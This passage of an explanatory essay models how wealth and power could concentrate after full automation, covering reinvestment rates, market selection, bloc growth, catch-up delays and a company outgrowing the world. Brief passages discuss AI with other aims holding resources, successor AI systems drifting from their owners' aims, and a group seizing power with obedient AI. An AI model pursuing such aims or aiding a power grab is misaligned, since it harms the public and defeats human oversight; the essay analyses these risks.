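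Governments could also stop growth well before any physical limit. Binder thinks a lasting halt is unlikely, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be vastly richer than those that didn't, and "someone would say yes". His argument depends on the other countries being unable or unwilling to stop the one that allows them. If they could enforce a halt after four doublings, when the economy was 16 times its present size, an owner who started with a 10% share and had a 5% growth advantage would hold only 11%.

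## Owners who reinvest at different rates

Binder's fastest growth rates assume that owners turn everything they produce into more factories, machines and power plants. Most owners will want to consume some of their output, and some will consume a larger fraction than others. Once machines do all the work, that difference alone could give some owners a growth advantage much larger than 5%.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with two countries of equal size, each able to grow at 0.80 a year. The first reinvests all of its output, while the second reinvests half and consumes the rest, so it grows at 0.40 a year. After two years, the first has grown by a factor of e^1.6, or 4.95, and the second by e^0.8, or 2.23. The first is then about 2.2 times as large, which Binder rounds to twice.

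The thrifty country has a growth advantage of 100%, so it gains one doubling on its rival for every doubling the rival completes. The rival doubles every 1.7 years and needs 22.5 years for 13 doublings. By then the thrifty country would have doubled 26 times and would be 8,192 times as large as the rival.

On a shared planet, neither would get that far. If the ceiling is 13 doublings above their combined starting size, they reach it after about 12 years. By then the thrifty country has doubled 14 times and the other 7 times, so the thrifty country holds 99.2% of the total. The other is still far from poor, since its industry and consumption have each grown 128-fold.

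### Why saving would matter more after automation

Differences in saving have not had such dramatic effects so far. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, attributes this to the way machines and workers depend on each other. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When rich people add machines faster than the workforce grows, wages rise and each new machine earns less, which lowers the return on their savings.

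Full automation would remove this brake. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, because other robots could work alongside them, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Anyone who kept saving more than others would then pull further ahead. If some essential tasks still required people, the brake would remain, and Binder's example would overstate the advantage of saving more.

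According to Trammell, wealth would eventually belong to those who start richest, are most patient, take the right amount of risk and can commit themselves or their heirs to keep investing that way. The last condition matters because people in an automated economy would have no wages to rebuild a squandered fortune.

Starting shares are very unequal, at least among households. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the public stock that households held, while the bottom half owned 1%. An average household in the top group therefore owned about 2,700 times as much stock as an average household in the bottom half. To catch up, the poorer household would have to double its holdings 11.4 more times than the richer one. If the richer household doubled its holdings 13 times, the poorer one's would have to grow 88% faster. Trammell instead expects rich people's holdings to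 grow faster, because rich people have tended to save more and can buy into private companies that small investors cannot reach.

### How much an owner would choose to reinvest

Economists often model this choice with the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. It describes a planner who weighs consumption today against consumption later:

growth = (g − ρ)/η.

Here g is the fastest growth the economy can sustain with full reinvestment. Impatience, ρ (rho), is the rate at which the planner discounts benefits only because they come later. η (eta) measures how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as the planner gets richer. Doubling consumption halves the value of another dollar if η is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

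The rule follows from a simple comparison. A dollar reinvested today grows at rate g. Meanwhile, the planner's valuation of a future dollar falls at rate ρ because of impatience. It also falls at η times the growth rate of consumption, because a richer planner needs the dollar less. The planner has no reason to save more or less when the gain and the losses cancel:

g = ρ + η × growth.

Rearranging this shows that the planner reinvests about 1/η of output when ρ is small compared with g. If η is 2, the planner reinvests half, as the slower of Binder's two countries does.

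Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists by Drupp and colleagues (2018) on what value of η to use. The most common answer was 1 and the mean was 1.35. With negligible impatience, the holdings of a planner with η = 1 grow 35% faster than those of a planner with η = 1.35. If the faster planner starts with 10% of the total, it has 45% after the total has doubled 9 times, 65% after 13 doublings and 99.8% after 44. If it starts with half, it has 92% after 13.

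The table below compares several differences in taste. In every row, g is 0.59 a year, Binder's emergency rate with construction lags, and the faster owner starts with a 10% share. In the rows that vary impatience, η is 1 for both owners.

| Faster owner compared with slower owner | Growth advantage | Share after 13 doublings | Share after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience of 1% a year against 4% | 5% | 15% | 37% |
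| η of 1 against 1.35 | 35% | 65% | 99.8% |
| Impatience of 1% a year against 20% | 49% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| Reinvests everything against half | 100% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Ordinary differences in impatience matter little when the return on reinvestment is high. In an economy that could grow at only 6% a year, the owner in the first row would grow two and a half times as fast as its rival. At 59% a year, the same three-point gap in impatience is small compared with the return. Differences in η still matter at high returns, because η divides the whole return.

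An owner that sees a one-in-five chance each year of losing everything to a coup, a war or confiscation should discount the future at about 20%, the rate in the third row. Binder notes that rapid AI-driven growth may be an unstable time, when such risks are large enough to matter. An owner that believes it is safe, rightly or wrongly, would reinvest more and gain on a more fearful rival as long as no such loss occurred.

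The survey is weak evidence about how much real owners would differ. The economists surveyed said how they would set a number in a model, not how states or billionaires spend their money. The gap between the mean and the most common answer is only a convenient example. Binder also mentions published estimates ranging from about 1 to 2, which is wide enough to include the twofold difference in growth.

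The rule also describes one planner in an isolated economy. Binder points out that firms compete for market share and countries for power, so fear of falling behind may push owners to reinvest more than they would based on their tastes alone. That pressure would narrow the differences in reinvestment rates if all owners responded to it equally.

Politics may prevent that. Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality* (2026), an interview with Trammell, considers whether autocracies could outgrow democracies. If an autocrat held consumption to a fifth of output while voters elsewhere insisted on half, the autocracy would grow 60% faster. If the two started level, the autocracy would hold 97% of their combined output after 13 doublings. But an autocrat might just as easily spend the money on luxuries instead of reinvesting it.

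### Evidence from financial markets

Economists have studied a similar contest among investors since the 1950s. The idea, often associated with Milton Friedman, is that markets take money from people who make bad decisions and give it to people who make good ones. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, survey the conditions under which this works. Investors with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth if

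- markets are complete, so that investors can bet on every possible event,
- the economy is bounded, so that total output stays between fixed limits,
- all investors are equally patient.

If patience varies, each investor's fate in a complete, bounded market depends on a survival index:

index = −ρ − D.

Here ρ is impatience, as in the Ramsey rule, and D measures how wrong the investor's beliefs are. D is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the one the investor assigned. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything, whatever their attitude to risk.

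A repeated coin toss shows how D works. The coin is fair, but one investor thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. Then

D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020.

Suppose this investor bets against an equally patient one who knows the coin is fair, and both have logarithmic preferences (an η of 1). On average, the logarithm of their wealth ratio moves by 0.020 per toss in favour of the investor who is right. That investor should be twice as rich as the other after 34 tosses and hold 90% of their combined wealth after 108. But each toss moves the ratio by about 20% one way or the other, so it takes roughly 100 tosses for the average gain to match the typical effect of luck.

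The investor with the wrong belief can also make up for it by saving more. If it discounts the future by 2% a toss and its rival discounts it by 4%, their two indexes are almost equal. If it were slightly more patient than that, it would eventually end up with all the wealth, even if it never corrected its belief about the coin.

An automated economy would break all three conditions, and the most important failure concerns growth. Blume and Easley show that when total output grows without limit, the index gains another term, (1 − η) multiplied by the growth rate, where η is the same as in the Ramsey rule. A low η now helps an investor survive. In an economy growing at 0.5 a year, having an η of 1 rather than 1.35 raises the index by 0.175 a year, more than eight times the penalty for being wrong about one coin toss a year. While growth lasts, willingness to postpone consumption can easily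 matter more than having accurate beliefs.

Incomplete markets further weaken the link between accurate beliefs and wealth. Investors who are too optimistic about an asset can bid up its price until more realistic investors prefer to consume, and the optimists then gain a larger share of wealth by saving more. Markets between rival states would be very incomplete, since nobody can insure a government against losing a war.

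While these results concern who wins in the end, Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) examines how fast selection works. It models an economy in which some investors know the average growth rate and others are wrong about it. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones cannot survive in the limit, but in the calibrated model their elimination is "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences can let a mistaken investor take over the market while remaining badly wrong.

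Blume and Easley's index can give a sense of the timescale. Suppose that annual growth averages 2% but varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year, and that one investor expects 2.5%. If growth follows a bell curve, D is half the square of the error divided by the spread:

D = (0.5/2)²/2 = 0.031 a year.

With logarithmic preferences and complete markets, an investor's share of wealth would take about 35 years to fall from half to a quarter. That is a long time for an investor, but an economy growing at 2% a year would double only once in that time.

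The conversion works the other way after automation. If the economy doubles every 1.2 years, 35 years contain 29 doublings, far more than Earth has room for. If growth ended after thirteen doublings, it would last about 16 years, and an investor whose share shrank at the same yearly rate as before would still hold 38% at the end. As with replacement events, faster growth leaves time for fewer settled bets before the economy reaches its ceiling.

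Selection on beliefs is much quicker in some models. In Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden's *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (2013), investors can buy many assets instead of one. An investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of its wealth in about 25 years, slightly longer than an economy growing at 3% takes to double. At the same yearly pace, an investor in the automated economy would keep about 15% of its wealth over the 16 years that 13 doublings take, a loss of about 2.7 doublings. Mistakes of this kind could therefore matter almost as much as the 35% difference in growth.

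Owners advised by good AI should make fewer such mistakes. Trammell expects everyone with the same budget to get equally good investment advice, at least eventually. Owners would still differ in how much they save and how much risk they accept, because the same quality of advice would not give them the same preferences.

Trammell reaches much the same result about risk for investors as Lo and Zhao do for AI lineages. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, nearly all wealth eventually goes to those who roughly maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, which investors call the Kelly rule. Trammell advises people who start small to take unusual risks because, although they will probably go bust, they have no other hope of catching up.

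### When slower owners copy faster ones

All these calculations assume that one owner keeps its growth advantage for the whole contest and that nobody copies its methods. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that AI with other aims controls 1% of all resources and humans control 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI does, and humans should keep 99%. Christiano credits the argument to Jessica Taylor.

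The same reasoning applies to owners whose AI systems serve them faithfully. With perfect copying, their expected shares would stay the same after another 13 doublings or another 1,000. This holds only on average, so luck can still make one owner rich and another poor.

Copying has to be quick, though, because even a perfect copy doesn't win back the share an owner has already lost. If Binder's slower country started reinvesting everything after two years, it would then grow as fast as the other country, and its share of the total would stay at 31%. If it started after four years, its share would stay at 17%.

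Whether copying is quick enough depends on how fast the economy grows. Blume and Easley make a similar distinction for markets. In a slow market, such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade, so learning has more effect than the shift of wealth from losers to winners. In big financial markets, they may trade much faster than they learn. If an industrial economy doubled every year, owners would have months to copy a rival's methods, rather than the decades they have today. AI might speed up copying too, but owners would still need access to those methods, which secrecy or complexity may prevent.

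Reinvestment should be among the easiest methods to copy, since it requires no secret technology. But owners who reinvest must give up consumption, which may be what they wanted the wealth for.

The usual reply is that a patient owner can grow as fast as its most ruthless rival until growth ends, then spend the proceeds on whatever it likes. Fast growth makes this more plausible. At 3% a year the original owners would not live to spend the proceeds, but at Binder's rate with lags they would wait only 16 years. Once everyone reached the resource limit, an owner could consume its income without falling behind, as long as it maintained its machines and defences.

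An owner whose aims scale with resources loses nothing by waiting. Someone who values the billionth paperclip as much as the first has an η of zero and little reason to spend early. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, and doesn't mind when they occur, has the same incentive to wait. Both would reinvest everything, so their resources would grow at the same rate, and faster than those of an owner that wanted a comfortable life for its citizens throughout the boom.

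Much depends on whether that comfort stays at a fixed level or rises with output. Let an owner with resources K₀ spend a fixed amount c every year and reinvest the rest. After t years it has

(K₀ − c/g) × e^(gt) + c/g.

Apart from the small constant at the end, this is what the owner would have had if it had started with K₀ − c/g and spent nothing. If c is half of the owner's first-year output, c/g is half of K₀. The owner then falls at most one doubling behind a rival that also starts with K₀ but reinvests everything. Its share of their combined total starts at a half and falls to no less than a third, however long growth continues.

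The slower country in Binder's example also began by consuming half of its output, but it let consumption rise with output and ended with less than 1%. An owner that can persuade its people to wait for more can therefore keep them at their present standard of living, or even several times better, and lose only a modest part of its final share. An owner that cares about both the present and the distant future could do this by dividing its wealth into a fund for current spending and a fund that reinvests everything. The second fund's starting size would then matter more than the owner's total wealth.

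### What owners can't copy or won't

Other reasons for falling behind also either set an owner back once or slow it down for as long as growth lasts.

A cautious owner might spend a year working out whether its plans are wise while an incautious one starts building. At 1.2 years per doubling, the delay puts the cautious owner 0.83 of a doubling behind and reduces a share of one half to 36%. That is a large loss for a year's thought, but it doesn't increase with the number of rounds. If the owner instead pauses before every new kind of machine, it falls further behind each time.

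Scruples usually slow an owner's growth permanently. Suppose an owner refuses to use methods that involve lying, exploitation or suffering, and this reduces its growth rate by a tenth. A less scrupulous rival then grows 11% faster than it does. If the two start level, the scrupulous owner holds 28% of their combined resources after that total has doubled 13 times, and 4% after 44 doublings. It could technically copy its rival's methods, but that would defeat its purpose. For example, a utilitarian who causes a great deal of suffering to prevent suffering later may not reduce suffering overall.

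Ensuring that successors share an owner's values is a similar burden, because even faithful AI systems will design new ones, and each generation needs checking. If the checks take 5% of what an owner could otherwise reinvest, an owner that skips them grows about 5% faster. But its successors may not keep its aims, in which case the winner is a successor that nobody planned.

Feeding, housing and providing medicine for a fixed population of biological humans would be a fixed cost, which becomes trivial after a few doublings. Protecting them could cost much more, because defences have to keep up with rivals' weapons, which may grow along with the rest of the economy.

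Some aims may spread by persuasion instead of growth. If people find one set of values easier to believe in than another, an owner can adopt a rival's values while its factories run as before, and copying the rival's industrial methods doesn't prevent this. The symmetry argument also depends on owners recognizing their own long-term interests. A government or a billionaire may give an AI short-sighted instructions, and an obedient system would carry them out.

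The direction of these effects isn't always obvious. Honesty can make an owner a better trading partner, and a reputation for cruelty can unite everyone else against an owner. But it would be quite a coincidence if no difference in values affected growth.

### Agreeing to spend more

Owners who all reinvest out of fear of each other may all be worse off than if they had all reinvested less. They could agree that everyone must consume a minimum fraction of output. Trammell suggests this kind of spending requirement for individuals, to stop the thriftiest from outgrowing everyone else.

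The minimum spending rate would have to be high. American foundations must generally spend 5% of their assets a year, but a fund that earned 59% and spent 5% would still grow at 54%. The rule would have to make Binder's thrifty country consume half of its output to slow its growth to the other country's pace. Even then, the other country would not regain any share it had already lost. An owner that values expansion for its own sake would also have no reason to agree to the rule.

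Progressive taxes on capital could even reverse the divergence, but capital can move to avoid them. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor then puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country ends up with twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, and after one year if it is 100%. A country that stayed out of an international tax agreement could soon attract enough industry to outgrow the members and resist their sanctions. Owners would probably have to reach such an agreement early, before any of them was strong enough to do without it.

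Land may protect owners who reinvest slowly better than treaties do. Natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income today, and Trammell thinks that fraction could stay low for a long time. But it would presumably approach 100% as solar panels and robot factories filled the planet, because more and more machines would depend on a fixed supply of sunlight. An owner with half of the world's land could reinvest very little during the boom and still collect half of the income from sunlight at the end. It would have to refuse every offer for the land in the meantime and defend it against neighbours with far more machines.

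## A leader that outgrows everyone else

In the calculations so far, an owner increased its share by doing something differently, such as saving more of its output. Under superexponential growth, an owner could also increase its share just by starting out larger, even if every owner followed the same strategy. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, makes this argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and describes it as speculative and tentative.

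### When larger economies grow faster

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy's growth rate does not depend on its size. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at 3% a year, the ratio stays at eight. Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can turn output into more workers, who produce more output. Davidson expects this loop to raise the growth rate as the economy expands, and illustrates it with the equation

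Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Doubling an economy therefore doubles its growth rate, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Output would become infinite at t = 1/(kY₀), so the equation can only describe the years before some limit intervenes. For a country that starts at 3% a year, that point is 33 years away, and the first doubling takes up half of the time.

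Consider two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other, one with 60% of world output and the other with 40%. For each bloc, 1/Y falls at the same constant rate, k, so the difference between the two values of 1/Y never changes. If r is the starting ratio of the larger bloc to the smaller one, and R is a later ratio, then the larger bloc's output must grow by a factor of

(R − 1)/(r − 1)

to get there. With 60% against 40%, r is 1.5, and a 99% share means that R is 99. The larger bloc must grow by a factor of 98/0.5, or 196, which takes 7.6 doublings. In the same time, the smaller bloc only triples. A bloc that starts with 51% needs 11.2 doublings, while its rival grows 25-fold. World output doubles 6.9 times in the first case and 10.3 times in the second, so both contests could finish within the 13 doublings available on Earth.

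Competition here amplifies differences in starting shares. A lead of two percentage points grows into almost complete dominance, even when the blocs are equally thrifty and skilled. Early luck could also decide the winner. A shock that reduced the 51% bloc's output by 4% would put it slightly behind, and growth would then amplify its rival's lead.

Davidson also explains the result in terms of time. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead of it on the same growth path. It stays 14 years ahead, but once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, or a factor of 128 in output.

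How much a lead grows depends on how sharply growth accelerates. In Davidson's equation, the growth rate doubles each time output does. The learning curves in *The Industrial Explosion* suggest that it doubles only once for every three doublings of output. The method is the same in that case, except that 1/Y^(1/3) falls at a constant rate instead of 1/Y. The table shows the larger bloc's share after 9 doublings of world output (roughly the limit for keeping the biosphere) and after 13.

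| Starting share | Rate doubles with every doubling: after 9 | After 13 | Rate doubles every three doublings: after 9 | After 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 98% | 99.8% | 58% | 69% |
| 55% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | 81% | 95% |
| 60% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 93% | 99% |

With the slower acceleration, a 60% bloc still ends up with nearly everything, but a 51% bloc has only about two-thirds.

A limit on how fast economies can grow has a similar effect. Suppose the larger bloc starts out growing fast enough to double its output in a year, and no economy can double in less than six weeks. Once both blocs reach that limit, they grow equally fast and their shares stop changing. Even under Davidson's equation, a bloc that started with 60% of output would level off at about 99%, but one that started with 51% would level off at about 59%. A narrow majority becomes decisive only if growth can speed up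 enormously.

### Who belongs to the leading bloc

Davidson's equation treats each economy as self-contained, but countries trade. If two countries trade extensively, their growth depends on their combined output, and the larger trading bloc outgrows the smaller one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with everyone else while they kept trading with each other, the rest of the world's share would rise from 75% to 99% by the time its output had doubled 5.6 times. American output would grow by only about 50% in that time. To outgrow the rest of the world, a leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with its allies.

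Davidson thinks a country could come to produce most of the world's output by leading in AI. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 72% of the total. The same increase would take China's share from about 20% to two-thirds. The precedent is weak, since Britain took four centuries and never came close to a majority.

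An alliance could start closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, the United Kingdom 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they have 50.5%, so the alliance would lose its majority if Canada left. Unless AI first raised its members' share, it would be even weaker than the 51% bloc in the table.

The United States might instead try to bargain its way to a majority of world output by trading with other countries one at a time. Davidson doubts this would work. A country with a quarter of world output would have little bargaining power, because its share would shrink towards zero if it refused to trade. The obvious compromise is to split the gains so that every country's share stays the same.

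A bloc with a majority would still need things it cannot make. Chip production, for example, passes through many countries, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. This would set both sides back by 1.6 doublings and leave their shares unchanged, and the larger side would then pull ahead. The larger side might accept the loss, or threaten to end trade to negotiate terms that let it outgrow the others anyway. It could also reduce trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

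This reply assumes that both sides lose about equally. If a 60% bloc's output fell to a fifth while its rivals' fell to a third, its share would drop to 47% and it would be outgrown itself. On Davidson's equation, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third, which is a large setback when a doubling takes years but a trivial one when it takes weeks. A 60% bloc would therefore do better to keep trading at first. It needs 6.9 doublings of world output after the break, so on Earth it could wait for about six of the 13 doublings before it stops trading.

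Members of the winning bloc might also worry that part of it will later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output, 51 of whom form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson gives several reasons why people might join anyway. Some would take the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or AI could help its members make binding promises. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing.

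The number of doublings available also limits how many splits can occur. Each contest between such evenly matched sides takes 10.3 doublings of the total, so Earth has room for only one. If two-thirds of the members turned on the other third each time, each split would take about six doublings, and two would fit within 13.

### Copying the leader's technology

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads, so followers can copy what a leader has to invent. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing methods. If followers keep catching up, a leader may never gain enough from its size to outgrow them.

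AI has spread quickly so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the belief that a country can hold a lasting lead in AI. Its evidence includes a 280-fold fall in the cost of running AI between November 2022 and October 2024, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 after spending $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for American developers. But lower running costs help the leader too, and matching one model is much easier than matching an industrial economy.

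Davidson nevertheless expects a lot of diffusion by default, because AI that can think but not build needs factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside any one country. American AI systems might show German workers how to build robots with German machines, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. American AI companies would compete to make such deals, and to stop them the US government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer. Even then, buyers could take apart any robot or chip they got hold of, and developers could train their own models on the outputs of any AI that was for sale.

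Production could spread to other countries and still serve American aims if American companies owned the German factories or gradually bought up the world's machinery. But Germany could tax the factories, and competition among AI companies might leave most of the profit with their German partners. Davidson leaves open how the gains would be divided.

A deliberate effort to stop diffusion might still succeed. Davidson thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends its restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a Chinese-led bloc could do the same. Alternatively, a small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it block trades that private companies would otherwise make. Davidson is unsure whether diffusion would keep an American-led bloc below 90% of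 world output.

Even when copying works, a follower six months behind trails the leader by 0.4 of a doubling if the leader doubles every 1.2 years, but by six doublings, or a factor of 64, if the leader doubles every month. AI would speed up copying mainly for followers whose own AI was nearly as good as the leader's. Human engineers would still need months to work out how a new robot was made, and by then it might be obsolete.

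### The cost of arriving late

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for Coefficient Giving, models what a delay of this kind would cost poor countries. In each country, firms hand a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people. The quality-adjusted cost of machines falls everywhere at the same rate, but poor countries have lower wages, costlier finance and less reliable electricity, so they reach that point later. The delay is

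D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage),

where h is the time machine costs take to halve. If costs halve every three years and a country's ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times less favourable than the leader's, it automates each task about ten years later.

In the central scenario, automation raises annual growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% over 15 years. A poor country gets the same 16-point boost ten years later. Latham-Proença compares the country's income with what it would have been without the delay. The gap widens for 25 years and then stops at

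e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95.

A delay of ten years thus puts a country about 2.3 doublings behind. If two countries were otherwise identical, the late one would end up with 17% of their combined income. The gap stops growing because the growth rate stops rising. In Davidson's equation, the follower also stays a fixed number of years behind, but the leader keeps accelerating, so the same delay puts the follower more and more doublings behind.

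The same delay also produces a larger gap when growth is faster. At 59% a year, Binder's emergency rate with construction lags, a ten-year delay would produce about a 300-fold gap. The leader would have completed more than eight of Earth's 13 doublings before the late country began to speed up.

The ten-year estimate comes from how earlier technologies spread. Latham-Proença uses data from Comin and Mestieri, two economists who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow-adopting countries about six to eight years after fast-adopting ones. Poorer countries also used new technologies less once they had them, with non-Western countries averaging 47% of the Western level. Latham-Proença adds a few years to allow for this. These are averages for countries far from the frontier. A rival such as China, which the note counts as part of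 the frontier, would probably have a much shorter delay.

The most important assumption about diffusion is that it eventually finishes, giving the late country the whole boost. If a country could automate only three-quarters of the remaining tasks, its growth would level off at 12.1% on the note's formula while the leader grew at 18%. The gap would then double about every 12 years for as long as growth lasted. On the other hand, explosive growth might make adoption so profitable that delays would be shorter than they were for telephones and computers. The note also leaves out trade and investment between countries, which could widen or narrow the gap.

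Whether the gap lasts depends as much on growth after the boom as on the length of the delay. If growth in the leading countries slows to its old rate, the late country keeps growing quickly for another ten years and catches up. Davidson similarly argues that a leader that reaches the limits of technology would have only a temporary lead unless, while ahead, it had taken something that later arrivals could not produce for themselves, such as resources in space.

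A leader confined to its own territory would run out of sunlight first, and its followers could still grow using the sunlight on their own land. The United States, for instance, has only about 6% of the world's land. But a leader with fusion power could release enough heat to cause all the tolerable warming before its followers had built much. Any later growth of theirs would then push warming past the tolerable level.

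### When the gap closes and when it grows

Davidson and Latham-Proença each start from a particular pattern of growth. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) instead asks which conditions make an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) grow. Sytsma treats AGI as AI that can replace human labour in any kind of production. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in how good their technology is, how widely they use it and how much computing hardware they have. The leader starts with advantages that last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. After that, the same feedbacks determine whether every gap grows or shrinks.

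When hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens. If x is the technology gap and z is the gap in use, both measured as logarithms, then after the head start

dx/dt = ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx + bz.

The term a combines two opposing effects. Copying by the follower pushes a below zero, so the technology gap tends to close, and at −0.14 the gap would halve every five years. If better AI helps the leader build still better AI, a can be positive, and the gap then grows faster as it gets larger. The term b plays the same role for the gap in use, and Sytsma always keeps it negative. β measures how much using AI improves it, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

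The gaps close only if a + b is negative and ab is larger than βρ. For example, if a and b are both −0.2, ab is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. With both at 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the gap grows, even though copying alone would have closed it. Sytsma calls this route the development flywheel. The leader can also pull ahead through hardware, by spending its extra income on data centres and chips that the follower cannot afford.

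Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn randomly from wide ranges. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs. Between 39% and 62% of runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Two blocs that start equal reach a 100-fold gap after the ratio of their incomes doubles 6.6 times, which leaves them with 99% and 1% of their combined income. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. With fast investment, extending the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the proportion of runs with 100-fold gaps from 46% to 62%.

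Most of these results follow from the range chosen for a. Sytsma drew it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so a was positive in about 2,500 runs, or five-eighths of them. Since b is always negative, ab is negative in those runs and can never exceed βρ, so the gap always grows. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases with a 100-fold gap. In the other 1,500 or so runs, copying tended to close the technology gap, and only 82 of them, about one in 18, reached a 100-fold gap. Hardware investment caused 80 of those cases and the development flywheel caused 2. Someone who thinks that copying will outpace self-improvement should put the chance of a 100-fold gap nearer to 5% than 50%.

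An assumption about copying also helped set the upper end of the range. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software now improves by a factor of e^1.4, or about four, each year, and that automating AI research could quadruple this pace. The extra progress is three times the present pace. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader after others have copied what they can:

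0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53,

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. Nobody has measured the share that stays with the leader. If it were a tenth instead of a quarter, the upper end would be about 0.2.

The equations also leave out a common feature of catch-up growth: a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that including this would make divergence less common and turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The model has no explicit trade between the blocs either, so it cannot be used to test Davidson's point that AI companies might build most of their robots abroad.

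In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that DeepSeek's success does not rule out a lasting lead, because a follower can match the leader's best models while still having fewer data centres and using AI less. The simulations include this possibility, but it rarely led to a 100-fold gap. It also took longer, with a median of 14.5 years to reach that gap, compared with about 10 years when the technology gap was self-reinforcing.

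Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The most forceful response, which restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its construction of hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases where copying tended to close the technology gap, but in only 12% of those where the technology gap was self-reinforcing. Acting earlier helped, especially in the self-reinforcing cases. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would also need leverage over the leader, such as control of a machine or material the leader needed.

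In this model, both blocs follow the same rules until the follower intervenes, so the bloc that is ahead when the feedbacks become dominant wins every contest that diverges. Strategy mainly consists of trying to change the feedbacks, for example by keeping technology secret or cutting off a rival's supplies.

### One company against the rest of the world

A single company would start with far less than half of world output, so its size would be a disadvantage. Davidson considers whether a monopoly on the best AI could make up for this. The company might be the first to automate AI research, improve its systems quickly and then buy most of the world's AI chips. It would control almost all cognitive work but very few factories, and it would have to build physical capital before a rival caught up.

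Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. Suppose that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else has. The company has gone from 0.25% of the total to more than half. A technological lead could overturn starting shares in this way, whereas the advantage of size can only amplify them. Past the halfway point, the company would have the advantage of size as well.

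Whether the company could outgrow everyone else depends on how quickly its capital doubles. Davidson expects physical capital to take about a year to double in the period soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. If growth accelerated as in *The Industrial Explosion*, the company's initial growth rate could be lower than one doubling a month, but it would still need to be at least one doubling every 2.4 months.

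It is easier for a company than for a country to refuse sales that would help rivals catch up. Even so, Davidson originally judged this outcome plausible but unlikely. In a later addition to the essay, Davidson writes that the nine months should start after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software, rather than when AGI first arrives. By then the company would have much more capable AI to design its robots and factories, which makes monthly doubling less far-fetched and this outcome somewhat more likely.

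The company would also need governments to let it continue. Its growing industrial base could be turned to making weapons, which would give any government a strong reason to step in. If its capital doubled every month, the company would still have only $64 trillion after six months, less than a sixth of what the rest of the world had. A government that noticed by then would have three months left to act.

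## AI models replaced while their owners stay

A company trying to outgrow the rest of the world would use many AI models along the way. Developers now replace their leading models every few months, while the company remains. The number of rounds of selection before a deadline therefore depends on whether selection acts on models or on their owners, and there can be hundreds of times as many rounds for models as for owners.

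### Two new leaders in two weeks

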